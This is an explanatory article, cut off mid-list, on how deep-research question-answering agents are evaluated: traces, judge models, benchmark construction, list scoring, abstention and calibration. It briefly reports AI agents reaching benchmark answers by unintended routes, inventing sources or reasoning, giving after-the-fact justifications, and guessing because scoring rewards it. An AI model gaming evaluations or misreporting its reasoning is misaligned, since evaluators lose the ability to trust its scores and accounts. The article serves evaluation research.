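# How deep-research question-answering agents are evaluated: answer correctness, tool-use traces and rewards from outcome labels

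## What does a deep-research agent do, and what record does it leave?

A deep-research agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that answers a question by searching, reading pages and reasoning over many steps. OpenAI presented one as a ChatGPT feature in *Introducing deep research* (2025). A person types a request, and the model browses the web for 5 to 30 minutes before returning a report with citations. Simpler systems search once and answer from the results, whereas a deep-research agent chooses each new search based on what it has already found and may continue for tens of steps.

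Researchers often test deep-research agents on questions with one short answer, such as a name or a date, because graders can usually check these answers objectively, whereas judging a long report is partly a matter of taste. A fixed set of such questions is a benchmark, and the share that an agent answers correctly is its accuracy. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, observe that researchers still report progress mainly through such scores and pay little attention to the search that produced each answer.

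### The loop of reasoning, tool call and result

According to *RE-TRAC* (2026), most existing deep-research agents follow a pattern called ReAct. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a language model alternate between "thoughts", which are free text, and actions, which are requests to a tool. Only actions reach the outside world. A thought adds to the text the model works from at the next step, but returns no result.

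In an invented example, a deep-research agent is told that a botanist drew the first printed map of the island of Torvay and left her notebooks to a museum. The agent is asked who the director of that museum is.

The model first writes that it must find the mapmaker, then sends the query "first printed map of Torvay" to a search engine. The program around the model, called the harness, runs the search and adds the results to the model's text. One result names a botanist, Ilse Marrend. The model writes that it now needs the notebooks, searches for "Ilse Marrend notebooks" and opens a library page that places them in the Harnby Museum. It then opens the museum's staff page, which lists Edda Quillon as director, and gives that name as its answer.

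Real runs are longer. Liu and colleagues ran six agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of 830 questions that uses a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents instead of the live web. The median number of searches per question ranged from 14 for the most accurate agent to 33 for the least accurate, while the median number of documents opened was between one and three. Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) report in *Glasseek* that a single run can include hundreds of tool calls.

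Deep-research agents have few tools. The agents in *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) have a web search, which returns short snippets with their addresses, and a page reader, which extracts the content of one page. Liu and colleagues provide a similar pair, with a search tool that returns five results, each cut to at most 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a second tool that fetches a whole document. OpenAI's developer guide *Deep research* also lists calls that look for a phrase within a page and calls that run code.

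Some runs never reach an answer. Liu and colleagues stopped any run that reached 128 turns or 150 minutes. A run can also end early because a tool fails or because the accumulated text no longer fits in the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. One of the six agents, Tongyi DeepResearch, ended 38.0% of its runs without an answer, overwhelmingly because the text outgrew the context window. Those runs count as failures in its accuracy score.

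### The trace as a sequence

The ordered record of one run is its trace, or trajectory. Let τ stand for a piece of reasoning text, *a* for an action and *o* for an observation, meaning the result that a tool returned. A run of *n* steps that ends in an answer then has the trace

ξ = (τ₁, a₁, o₁, τ₂, a₂, o₂, …, τₙ, aₙ)

The last action, aₙ, is the answer itself, so no observation follows it. In the Torvay run, a₁ is the query about the map, o₁ is the list of results, τ₂ is the remark about the notebooks, and aₙ is "Edda Quillon". At each step *t* the model produces its reasoning text and its action from the question *q* and everything so far:

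hₜ = (q, τ₁, a₁, o₁, …, τₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

An agent can take quite different paths in two attempts at the same question. *RE-TRAC* reports that agents are far more likely to answer correctly at least once in several attempts than in a single attempt, and presents this as a sign that repeated runs explore different routes.

In long runs, the full trace can contain information that is no longer in the text available to the model. *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) explains that some agents receive the whole history at every step and others receive a summary of it. In the system of Pang and colleagues, the harness has the model condense the history once the text passes a set length, and the run continues from the condensed version. If a run opened the Harnby staff page at step 10, and a summary at step 60 left out the director's name, the name would still be in the trace but the model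 would no longer have it.

### Marking the answer and marking the search

Benchmark builders supply a reference answer for each question, which they consider correct, often by starting from a known fact and working back to a question. An exact text match would reject a correct answer worded differently, such as "Dr E. Quillon", so a second language model, the judge model, usually compares the agent's answer with the reference. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, return either "correct" or "incorrect". The judge's instructions in *AgentGym2* (2026) allow a third verdict, "not attempted", for a response that omits the required information without contradicting the reference.

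This mark is the outcome label. With a* for the reference answer and J for the judge, it is

label = J(q, aₙ, a*)

The formula uses only the last element of the trace, so two runs that end in the same answer get the same label regardless of their earlier steps, unless the judge is inconsistent.

To evaluate the agent's process, a judge needs the trace as well as the answer. *Reading is not Reasoning* (2026) instructs the judge to score each run from 0 to 2 on five points: whether the agent used the evidence it retrieved, tracked people and their relations correctly, aimed its queries at the missing fact, stopped at the right time, and gave an answer that the retrieved text supports. The judge must not use success labels or check the final answer against outside knowledge. A run with a false answer can therefore score well if the retrieved text supports that answer.

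Either kind of judgement can become a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the behaviour in the better-scoring attempts more likely. Each complete attempt is called a rollout, and its score is the reward. An outcome reward is based on the outcome label, in the simplest case 1 for right and 0 for wrong, while a process reward is based on the steps. When Pang and colleagues train on a long rollout that summaries have split into several stretches, they give every stretch the final reward, so useful and useless searches in the same rollout are rewarded equally.

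### Four runs on one question

Suppose the benchmark's authors wrote the Torvay question in January, when Edda Quillon was the museum's director, and entered her name as the reference answer. The run described above (run A) took place in March.

In Run B, from the same week, the model searches once and finds only ferry timetables. It writes that the Harnby Museum probably holds such papers and that, as far as it remembers, Edda Quillon runs it. It answers "Edda Quillon" without establishing who drew the map or where the notebooks went.

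In run C, also from March, the model finds two candidates for the first map and compares their dates. A library catalogue dates a map by another botanist, Oda Fennimar, to 1861, ten years before Marrend's, but this is a misprint for 1881. The model looks for confirmation and finds a second site with the same date, copied from the catalogue. It then traces Fennimar's notebooks to a museum in Selwick, opens the museum's staff page and answers "Joren Halse", which is wrong even though each step follows from what the model had read.

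Run D takes place in September, after Quillon retired in July and Tomas Breck succeeded her. The model takes the same route as in run A, opens the same staff page, which now lists Breck, and answers "Tomas Breck". The judge compares this with the reference answer from January and marks it incorrect.

| Run | How the model reached its answer | Answer | True on the day? | Outcome label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
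| A | Found the mapmaker, the notebooks and the staff page | Edda Quillon | Yes | Right |
| B | Guessed from memory after one useless search | Edda Quillon | Yes | Right |
| C | Searched carefully but relied on a misprinted date | Joren Halse | No | Wrong |
| D | Took the same route as run A, after a change of director | Tomas Breck | Yes | Wrong |

A and B share one outcome label, and C and D share the other. Anyone who read the four traces would group them differently, because A and D are the same search on different dates, C is a decent search misled by a bad source, and B is hardly a search at all. If run B were repeated in September, its guess from memory, "Edda Quillon", would be false. The judge would still mark it right because the reference answer is frozen, and would mark a correct answer from a current page wrong.

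Early research found cases similar to both B and D. Yao and colleagues read 50 ReAct traces with correct answers to HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage, and found invented reasoning or facts in 6% of them. Their study doesn't establish how often this happens with current agents. They also found outdated reference answers, including one case where the agent had retrieved the current figure but the benchmark had the old one.

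How quickly a reference answer goes out of date depends on the subject. Finance is an extreme case. In *LiveSearch*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that the correct answer changed for 70% of their questions over three consecutive days. They therefore store each question with a small program that recomputes the answer daily from a financial data service, and they state the date of the answers used in each evaluation. Answers that change less often, such as the name of a museum's director, can also go out of date because a benchmark may stay in use for years.

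### What the harness logged and what the model wrote

A trace contains logged events and reasoning text, which is the model's own account of what it is doing and why. The logged events are tool calls and their results, such as the query the harness sent and the text the search engine returned. The log holds these regardless of how the model later describes them. A logged result may be false, as the misprinted catalogue was, since the log shows only that the model received it. The final answer is both a logged event and the model's claim about what is true.

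Logged results account for most of the record's text. In Liu and colleagues' runs, search snippets made up 66 to 85% of the text in the context window, opened documents 2 to 16%, and reasoning 3 to 25%.

How much of this record an outsider can obtain depends on the system. Liu and colleagues used only models with openly available weights and ran them in their own harness, which saved the reasoning, tool calls, results and answer. Commercial services return less. OpenAI's deep-research models return a list of searches, page openings and other tool calls, followed by the final message with its citations. *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's general guide to such models, states that the company does not expose the raw reasoning and that developers must request a summary if they want one. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes a similar policy for the Claude models. A different model writes the summary, and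 many Claude models return no reasoning text unless the developer requests it. The reasoning shown in a published trace may therefore be another model's paraphrase.

Even the raw text is uncertain evidence of why an agent acted as it did. Yao and colleagues said an advantage of their method was that people could inspect the model's thoughts to understand the basis of its decisions, and could tell which information came from memory and which came from outside. But *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites studies suggesting that an agent's plans and stated reasons for using a tool may not determine what happens, and may instead be plausible justifications after the fact.

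A reader can catch some of this from the log. If the model in run B had written that the museum's website confirmed Quillon as director, a reader could check the log and see that no tool call opened the website. Run A is harder to check because, although its log shows that the staff page reached the model, the model might have remembered Quillon's name from training and given the same answer without the page. To find out, a researcher would have to repeat the run with the page removed or the name on it changed, and see whether the answer changes.

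## How are the questions and reference answers made?

Writers of hard search questions often begin with the answer. The main example is BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI published in 2025 and that several later benchmarks reuse. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025), each BrowseComp writer picked an object, such as a person or a place, and then wrote a question that asked for it by listing properties that together fit only that object.

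### Working backwards from an answer

In an invented example, a writer starts from a lighthouse named Skerrin Light, which opened in 1874, appears on a postage stamp and had a keeper who later published a book. The writer leaves out the name and blurs the date to get the question "Which lighthouse opened in the 1870s, appears on a postage stamp and had a keeper who later published a book?"

Anyone who knows the name Skerrin Light can confirm the three facts in a few minutes, but someone with only the question has no distinctive name to search for and may have to check hundreds of lighthouses. Marking is also easy, because a judge model only needs to compare two short names.

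The three clues may also fit another lighthouse. Suppose there are 20,000 others, of which one in 10 opened in the 1870s, one in 50 appears on a stamp and one in 40 had a keeper who published a book. If these properties are independent, the expected number of other lighthouses that fit all three clues is

20,000 × 1/10 × 1/50 × 1/40 = 1

and the chance that no other lighthouse fits is about e⁻¹, or 37%. The writer could add that the book was about mosses. If that is true of one such book in 50, the expected number of rivals falls to 0.02 and the chance that there are none rises to 98%. But the new clue also helps the searcher, who can now look for books on mosses by lighthouse keepers. In practice nobody knows these frequencies, so someone has to search for rival answers.

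The last step is to discard the easy questions. According to Allabadi and colleagues, the BrowseComp writers checked that another person could not answer a question within ten minutes, and that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's deep-research agent all failed to answer it. Most agents scored below 10% on the finished benchmark, and the best, which used a great deal of computation, scored about 50%. This kind of filter measures difficulty only for the models available at the time. It also lets through some questions with wrong reference answers, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong.

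The resulting questions are unlike those real users ask. Someone who wants to know about Skerrin Light usually knows its name already. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) acknowledge a similar problem in *GAIA*, their own benchmark, where some questions sound unnatural because they include enough detail to leave only one correct answer. They write that a real user would ask something vaguer, and that a useful assistant would cite its sources or keep the most trustworthy one. They left that behaviour out of the benchmark because it is difficult to grade.

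### Parallel and sequential constraints

The clues about Skerrin Light are parallel constraints: they all describe the same object, and an agent can take them in any order. If S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the sets of lighthouses that fit each clue, the answer is the one lighthouse in all three sets:

S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ S₃ = {Skerrin Light}

The Torvay question has sequential constraints, where each step needs the result of the step before. An agent cannot look for the museum until it knows who drew the map, and cannot look for the director until it knows the museum:

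answer = director(museum(mapmaker(Torvay)))

An early mistake can make the later steps wrong too. In run C, a misprinted date led the agent to the wrong mapmaker and so to the wrong museum. If the steps are independent and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, it gets five in a row right only 59% of the time.

With parallel constraints, the agent can test a candidate against each clue separately, and one clear mismatch rules the candidate out. But the agent may accept a candidate that fits two clues without checking the third. Many questions combine the two structures. For instance, a question may give several parallel clues to a person's identity and then ask where that person's papers are.

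### From single answers to complete lists

GAIA (2023) was an early test of assistants that use tools. Its question writers started with facts from sources that seemed likely to last, such as Wikipedia, and combined them to produce an answer. Mialon and colleagues wanted tasks that people find simple but tedious. Human annotators answered 92% of the 466 questions correctly, compared with 15% for GPT-4 with plugins. Some questions come with a spreadsheet, an image or a sound file, so GAIA tests more than search.

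Two further annotators answered each GAIA question independently, and the question passed if both their answers matched the writer's. Only 68% of the questions passed as first written, and the team corrected or removed the rest. Mialon and colleagues estimate that producing and checking each question took two hours.

GAIA and BrowseComp mostly require one short answer, so an agent can stop once it finds and confirms that answer. In *DeepSearchQA*, Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) argue that real research often requires a complete list. Many of their 900 hand-written prompts require such a list. The agent has to merge duplicate names for the same item and decide when to stop searching, even though failing to find another item does not prove the list is complete.

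Suppose the reference list contains five lighthouses, and an agent returns four names, of which three are correct. Its precision P, the share of its names that are correct, is 3/4. Its recall R, the share of the reference list that it found, is 3/5. The benchmark's main score, F₁, combines them:

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R) = 0.67

Gupta and colleagues also count how often an agent's list matches the reference list exactly, and this answer would not.

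The paper describes every task in the benchmark as a chain in which each step depends on the last, but one of the sample tasks it analyses applies independent filters to a set of candidates and takes the intersection. An agent could apply those filters in any order.

To check a reference list, three reviewers researched the prompt without seeing the list. The team then compared the results, settled any conflicts and removed ambiguous prompts. Most prompts name a year or a fixed data source, so the correct list should not change.

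Google released DeepSearchQA together with a new version of its own research agent (Haas and Basu Mallick, 2025, *Build with Gemini Deep Research*). Kaggle, which Google owns, ran the published evaluation. Google's agent came first, with 66.1% of its answers exactly right, but GPT-5 Pro's 65.2% was well within the margin of error. The Google agent's F₁ score was higher, at 81.9%, because many of the lists it gave as answers were nearly right.

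### Adding documents to BrowseComp

BrowseComp supplies questions and answers but not the URLs of the pages that support the answers, so when an agent fails, researchers can't easily tell whether the search engine missed the evidence or the model misread it. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) set out to find supporting documents for every question and put them in a fixed corpus.

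The researchers first gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and had it search the web for evidence. For each clue in the question, o3 had to supply a web address and the passage that supported the clue. The researchers then tried to download the pages, but some did not exist because o3 had invented the address. They dropped any question if they could not download all of its pages.

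Fourteen university students spent more than 400 hours checking what remained. They marked the passage that justified each clue and judged whether the documents together were enough to answer the whole question. If not, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. Annotators who checked samples of each other's work agreed more than 80% of the time on average.

| Stage | Questions removed | Questions left |
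|---|---|---|
| Original BrowseComp | | 1,266 |
| o3 supplied no usable evidence | 124 | 1,142 |
| At least one page could not be downloaded | 137 | 1,005 |
| The question failed the human check | 175 | 830 |

The annotators also marked the gold documents, from which a reader can derive the final answer. A gold document doesn't have to state the answer explicitly. If the question asks how many papers someone published, the gold document could be a publication list whose entries the reader has to count. Each question has an average of 6.1 evidence documents, including 2.9 gold documents.

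The search would be too easy if the corpus contained only evidence, so Chen and colleagues added hard negatives, documents that resemble the evidence but do not support the answer. They had GPT-4o break each question into about seven simpler queries, sent these to Google and collected up to 100 results for each. In the lighthouse example, this would bring in pages about other lighthouses from the 1870s and other stamps. After they removed duplicates, the corpus had 100,195 documents.

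The 830 questions in BrowseComp-Plus are not a random sample of BrowseComp, because the process removed questions for which o3 could not supply evidence even when given the answer. The removed questions may be harder than average, so scores on the two benchmarks are not directly comparable.

### Looking for rival answers

The students confirmed that the documents support the reference answer, but did not have to show that no other answer fits the clues. In *CMASS*, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) keep a question only if it also passes that second check. They start with questions from BrowseComp-Plus, DeepSearchQA, part of HotpotQA and Total Recall QA, which includes questions that require a calculation over a whole set of items. They then look for the evidence in ClimbMix, a collection of 553 million documents that Nvidia built for training language models, without choosing documents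 to fit the benchmark questions.

A language model splits each question into separate facts and searches ClimbMix for documents that support them. A model acting as auditor then checks the result and looks for rival answers. The auditor can dismiss a rival only if a document shows that the rival doesn't fit one of the clues. Finding no information about the rival is not enough. A question is not accepted while a plausible rival remains unresolved.

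The auditor might find another lighthouse, Ardo Point, that appears on a stamp and had a keeper who wrote about mosses. The auditor can rule it out if a document in ClimbMix gives its opening date as 1902. If no document there gives the lighthouse's opening date, the question cannot pass as written, though the researchers may be able to add a clue that excludes Ardo Point.

When a question passes, another model, the "hunter", searches for further rival answers. A separate model checks that the documents support the hunter's conclusions, and one of the paper's authors reviews everything. If the question is changed, it goes through the checks again.

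Lists need a stricter test, because one missing item makes the reference answer wrong. The auditor can accept a list if a document names all the members or gives their number, or if the auditor can check every member of a fixed set, such as the provinces of a country. Otherwise it searches until it has confirmed or ruled out every plausible candidate. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues call this a best-effort judgement, since certainty would require checking all 553 million documents. About 35% of the facts they retained for questions about lists and totals serve to rule out a candidate.

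Only 423 questions passed, including 80 of the 830 from BrowseComp-Plus and 71 of the 900 from DeepSearchQA. The team left 243 unchanged and revised the other 180, changing the reference answer in 23. Questions also dropped out when ClimbMix lacked the evidence or the search missed it, so the low yield does not mean that most of the original questions are faulty. However, the audits found inaccurate clues in BrowseComp-Plus, and they found reference answers across the four sources that were out of date or had been wrong from the start.

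The auditing models also made mistakes. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues report that the models sometimes skipped a clue or overlooked an alternative, and that running them again could change which questions pass. The human review reduces this risk, but a single reviewer could miss the same alternative as the models.

### The live web and the fixed corpus

An agent on the live web faces the same obstacles as an agent working for a real user. In one test by Gupta and colleagues, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that supposedly contained all the data it needed, but stopped after reporting that it could not open the file. Google's agent found the same data, tried other sources and got part of the answer. A corpus of plain text removes such problems. It may also be far smaller than the web, and most documents in the BrowseComp-Plus corpus come from searches based on the questions themselves.

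Larger collections make the search more realistic. In *CORE*, Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) test agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 232 questions over six million Wikipedia articles, and an earlier set of 57 questions over the same 553 million documents as CMASS. They use a fixed corpus so that other researchers can reproduce the results, though they accept that it leaves out changes on the live web.

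Cost is another reason to avoid the live web. Commercial search services charge for access, and a long run can involve dozens of searches. Allabadi and colleagues used only 120 BrowseComp questions because the full set was too expensive for many academic groups. With a fixed corpus, much of the expense comes at the start, as with the 400 hours of annotation for BrowseComp-Plus. After that, researchers still pay to run the model, but they can search the documents on their own machines, even with CMASS's 559-gigabyte index.

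Live-web results are also hard to repeat. Allabadi and colleagues found that the same query ranked pages differently each time, so their agent sent each query several times and kept the URLs that appeared most often. Scores also depend on the search service, and OpenRouter, which sells access to many models, reports BrowseComp scores separately for four search services and several limits on the number of searches. Benchmark answers can leak onto the web too, and Anthropic lowered one of Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp scores from 83.97% to 83.73% after finding three more solutions that the model had reached by unintended routes. With a fixed corpus, the documents stay the same and the researcher controls the search program, but the model may still act differently between runs.

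Reference answers made with either approach can go out of date. On the live web, this happens when a page changes, as the museum's staff page did before run D. Mialon and colleagues try to prevent this by specifying the date or version of a page where necessary. Gupta and colleagues rely on dated sources but still expect to review their questions regularly, because websites disappear or change.

A fixed corpus with the January staff page would have avoided the error in run D, because the page and the reference answer would both name Edda Quillon. That answer would match the corpus but be out of date, and a model that remembered the new director from its training might be marked wrong for giving the current name. A question that states the date it asks about avoids this conflict.

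A compromise is to save web pages in advance and serve them to the agent as if it were browsing the live web. Epoch AI's *DeepResearchBench* describes one such system, RetroSearch. The pages keep their original content, but the agent can reach only the pages that were saved.

### Which benchmarks still separate models?

BrowseComp no longer separates the leading models clearly. In December 2025, GPT-5 Pro scored 59.5% and Google's research agent 59.2%, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Google’s New Deep Research Agent Scores SoTA Results on Benchmarks*. By autumn 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed the model of that name at 91.5%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 90.8% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol at 90.4%. These differences are too small to rank the three, because with 1,266 questions, a score of 91% has a 95% margin of about 1.6 points either way from sampling error alone. GPT-6 Astra beat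 GPT-5.6 Sol by 1.1 points on BrowseComp but by 20.6 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test.

How a developer runs a model can matter more than which leading model they choose. R&D World (2026), a trade magazine, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scores 88.0% when one agent works alone and 93.3% when several work together. Leaderboards can therefore rank models differently. Steel.dev lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.2%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra, while LLM Reference lists Sol at 90.4% for a single agent and records its multi-agent result separately. LLM Reference also lists Ornith-1.5, an open-weight model, at 86.6% in November 2026.

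Differences were larger on DeepSearchQA. In June 2026, LLM Stats, another site that collects results, listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.931 and Kimi K2.6, the best open model on its list, at 0.830. How much progress this represents depends on whether 0.931 is an F₁ score, for which the best result at launch was 0.819, or the share of exactly correct lists, for which the best was 0.661.

A leading model scores far higher on CMASS than smaller open ones. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 9B on each question once with search and once without. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

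| Source of the questions | Number | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.5 9B | GPT-6.1 Sol without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 80 | 85.0 | 27.5 | 16.3 | 52.5 |
| DeepSearchQA | 71 | 90.1 | 38.0 | 39.4 | 70.4 |
| Total Recall QA | 68 | 94.1 | 66.2 | 57.4 | 86.8 |
| HotpotQA | 204 | 94.6 | 65.7 | 70.1 | 89.7 |

The three models' scores differ most on the BrowseComp-Plus questions. Search also helps GPT-6.1 Sol most there, raising its score by 32.5 points, compared with only 4.9 on HotpotQA. On DeepSearchQA, much of the gap between the models comes from incomplete lists. Accepting answers that are correct but leave items out raises Gemma's score by 15.5 points and Qwen's by 14.1, but GPT-6.1 Sol's by only 2.8.

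These results do not show whether CMASS can rank the leading models, because only one of them took part. Ranking them would also be difficult with only 80 questions, since a score of 85% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, more than the whole gap between the best models on BrowseComp.

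## How is an answer marked, and how often is the mark wrong?

The best models on BrowseComp are now about a point apart, so even a small rate of marking errors could change their ranking. An answer can get the wrong mark because it is compared incorrectly with the reference answer, or because the reference answer is false, incomplete or out of date.

### Exact match, word overlap and judge models

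Exact match, usually applied after a program has removed capitals and punctuation, takes almost no compute and always gives the same result. But it rejects correct answers that are worded differently, and more elaborate rules have a similar problem. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses VerifyBench, a set of reasoning questions with hand-marked answers. A standard rule-based program gave the right verdict on only 66.95% of the easier part, mainly because it failed to recognise equivalent algebraic expressions.

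Word-overlap F₁ gives partial credit, but it can score a false answer above a correct one. Precision is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, and F₁ is their harmonic mean. Suppose the reference is "12 March 1874". The false answer "12 March 1875" shares two of its three words with the reference, so its precision, recall and F₁ are all 0.67. The correct answer "twelfth of March 1874" has a precision of 2/4 and a recall of 2/3, which gives an F₁ of 0.57.

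A judge model can mark the second date as correct and the first as wrong. On BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues use GPT-4.1 as the judge. Their instructions tell it to copy the agent's final answer, or write "None" if there isn't one, and then explain whether that answer differs meaningfully from the reference. The judge must not try to solve the question or argue for another answer. It replies "yes" if the answer matches the reference or, for numbers, falls within a small margin of it, and "no" if there is any ambiguity or inconsistency.

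The judge has the reference answer, so it doesn't need to know the answer itself, but its own knowledge can still interfere with the marking. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) investigates this kind of failure. In run D, a judge with knowledge of Tomas Breck's appointment might accept his name even though the reference answer is Edda Quillon. That mark would be factually correct but would violate the judge's instructions, and another judge might mark the same answer wrong.

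Instructions also vary. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues tell their judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, to allow harmless differences in wording and extra correct detail, and to accept any one of the alternatives the reference lists. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge on BrowseComp-Plus, where Chen and colleagues had used GPT-4.1. A small difference between scores from two papers may therefore come from the judges.

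### Marking a list

Suppose a question asks for every lighthouse on an invented coast, and the reference list has six. Agent X returns seven names. Two of them are old and new names for the same lighthouse, so the judge merges them, which leaves six. Five are on the reference list and one is not:

P = 5/6, R = 5/6, F₁ = 0.83

Agent Y returns only three names, all correct:

P = 3/3, R = 3/6, F₁ = 0.67

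Neither list matches the reference exactly, so both fail under strict marking. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues also report a relaxed mark, which accepts any list that contains at least one correct name and no wrong ones. Under this mark Y passes and X fails, even though X has the higher F₁. Someone compiling a full register would probably prefer X's list and remove the mistake, while someone who needed a few reliable examples would prefer Y's. The relaxed mark would also accept a single correct name, so it is a poor measure of how thoroughly an agent searched.

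The arithmetic depends on matching the names correctly. CMASS gives its judge the known aliases for each item on the reference list, and the judge must report which item each of the agent's names matches. A program then checks that the strict and relaxed verdicts follow from those matches. This check catches verdicts that contradict the reported matches, but it doesn't catch wrong matches.

Open-ended reports have no reference answer, so graders use a rubric, a list of things a good report should or should not contain. For *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 2,593 criteria for 101 prompts, with positive weights for merits and negative weights for faults. In one worked example, a report fully meets a criterion worth 5, misses one worth 3 and partly commits a fault worth −4. If partial cases get half marks, the report scores 5 + 0 − 2 = 3. If each criterion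 is marked only yes or no, the partial fault doesn't count and the score is 5.

Separate criteria work better than one overall grade. In *LiveResearchBench*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) had judge models rate reports on a single scale, such as 0 to 10. The ratings agreed with people's less than 60% of the time. If a report seemed good overall, the judge models rarely checked it in detail for errors.

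### Unfinished runs and abstentions

Liu and colleagues count unfinished runs as failures. The table shows how their six agents' scores change when those runs are excluded. The last column is the overall accuracy divided by the share of runs that finished.

| Agent | Unfinished runs (%) | Accuracy, all runs (%) | Accuracy, finished runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 9.8 | 74.1 | 82 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16.5 | 69.2 | 83 |
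| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.7 | 68.6 | 69 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 1.3 | 55.2 | 56 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 38.0 | 52.2 | 84 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12.8 | 38.0 | 44 |

Tongyi DeepResearch rises from fifth place to first in the last column. But it tended to run out of room on hard questions, and the other five agents scored only 10.5 to 59.0% on the questions it failed to finish. The last column therefore favours agents that fail to finish hard questions. Overall accuracy gives a fairer ranking, although a crash and a confident false answer lower it equally.

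Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues also count "I don't know" as a failure, even though their instructions for answering without search tell the model to write that when it does not know the answer. In that test, Qwen 3.5 9B used up its whole context window without giving a valid answer on 25 of the 80 BrowseComp-Plus questions, and those count as failures too.

When abstentions and wrong answers both score zero, guessing can raise an agent's score but never lower it. A guess with probability *p* of being correct has an expected score of *p*. Suppose two agents each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. The first abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets four more right and scores 64, but it also gives 36 false answers, so most people would rather rely on the first.

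A benchmark can change this by subtracting *k* points for each false answer. Guessing then has an expected score of

p − k(1 − p)

which is positive only if p > k/(1 + k). With k = 1, guessing pays only when the agent is more than 50% likely to be right, and with k = 3 the threshold is 75%. Under k = 1, the agent that abstains still scores 60, while the one that guesses falls to 64 − 36 = 28. A third verdict such as AgentGym2's "not attempted" makes it possible to score answers this way, but does not discourage guessing unless false answers cost something.

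A blind guess is unlikely to be right on BrowseComp because there are so many possible answers. But an agent that has narrowed the search to two candidates may have an even chance of guessing correctly, and right-or-wrong marking gives it no reason to say that it is unsure.

### Measuring stated confidence

BrowseComp-Plus tells agents to state a confidence between 0 and 100% with each answer. An agent is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it states 80%. To measure this, graders usually sort the answers into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. One common formula is

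calibration error = √( Σ (n_b / N) × (acc_b − conf_b)² )

where n_b is the number of answers in group *b*, N is the total, and acc_b and conf_b are the group's accuracy and average confidence.

Suppose an agent gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70% are right, and 40 answers at 50% confidence, of which 40% are right. The gaps are 0.2 and 0.1, so the calibration error is

√(0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.1²) = 0.167, or 16.7%

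Chen and colleagues found that agents with similar accuracy can differ greatly in calibration. With the same search program, GPT-4.1 answered 35.42% of questions correctly and Claude Opus 4 answered 36.14%, but their calibration errors were 54.67% and 12.79%. GPT-5, the most accurate model in that 2025 test, answered 70.12% correctly, with a calibration error of 9.11%. A low calibration error doesn't imply high accuracy, because an agent that always states 10% confidence and is right 10% of the time is perfectly calibrated.

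Part of a high calibration error may come from crashes and missing confidence scores. If a response has no confidence score, the judge in BrowseComp-Plus records 100%, so a run that breaks off before answering counts as a wrong answer given with complete certainty. By the formula above, an agent that was perfectly calibrated on 90% of its runs would have a calibration error of 32% if the other 10% broke off and formed their own group.

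Chen and colleagues suggest that models become better calibrated when they reason for longer. Their figures support this for the smaller of the two gpt-oss models, whose calibration error with the better search program fell from 36.34% at low effort to 27.81% at high effort. The larger model's error fell only from 40.96% to 40.34% with the same program, and rose from 43.59% to 46.48% with the weaker one.

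A model's stated confidence can still help in choosing between its answers. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FINEVERIFY*, ran GPT-5-mini four times on each of 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions. Choosing the answer with the highest stated confidence raised accuracy from 49.5% for a single run to 59.5%, while choosing the most frequent answer left it at 49.5%.

### Errors in the reference answers

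While building BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues found faults in the original BrowseComp. Some questions were wrong, including one whose writer had treated two people with the same name as one person. Another 13 had several valid answers or left the form of the answer unclear. A further 42 required distances from Google Maps, which makes them unsuitable for a fixed set of documents but is not an error.

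Chen and colleagues removed these questions, so they affect scores on BrowseComp but not on BrowseComp-Plus. The 13 ambiguous questions are only 1% of BrowseComp, but there are probably more, because the annotators did not have to look for other answers that fit.

Zhao and colleagues found more faults among the questions that Chen and colleagues had kept. They split each question into separate requirements, about 13 on average for BrowseComp-Plus. A model searches for evidence on whether a proposed answer meets each requirement, and labels the requirement "supported", "not found" or "contradicted". Human reviewers agreed with about 96% of the labels in the samples they checked.

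This produced two kinds of warning. In the first, an agent had given the reference answer, but the model found no support for one of the requirements or found evidence against it. In the second, two or more answers met every requirement. Two of the paper's authors independently inspected each flagged question and counted an error only if both agreed. They confirmed 10 errors in 200 questions.

The 10 errors do not all have the same effect on marking:

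- Four questions contain a false or inconsistent clue, but the reference answer stands. The clue may mislead an agent during its search, but an agent that gives the reference answer still gets the right mark.
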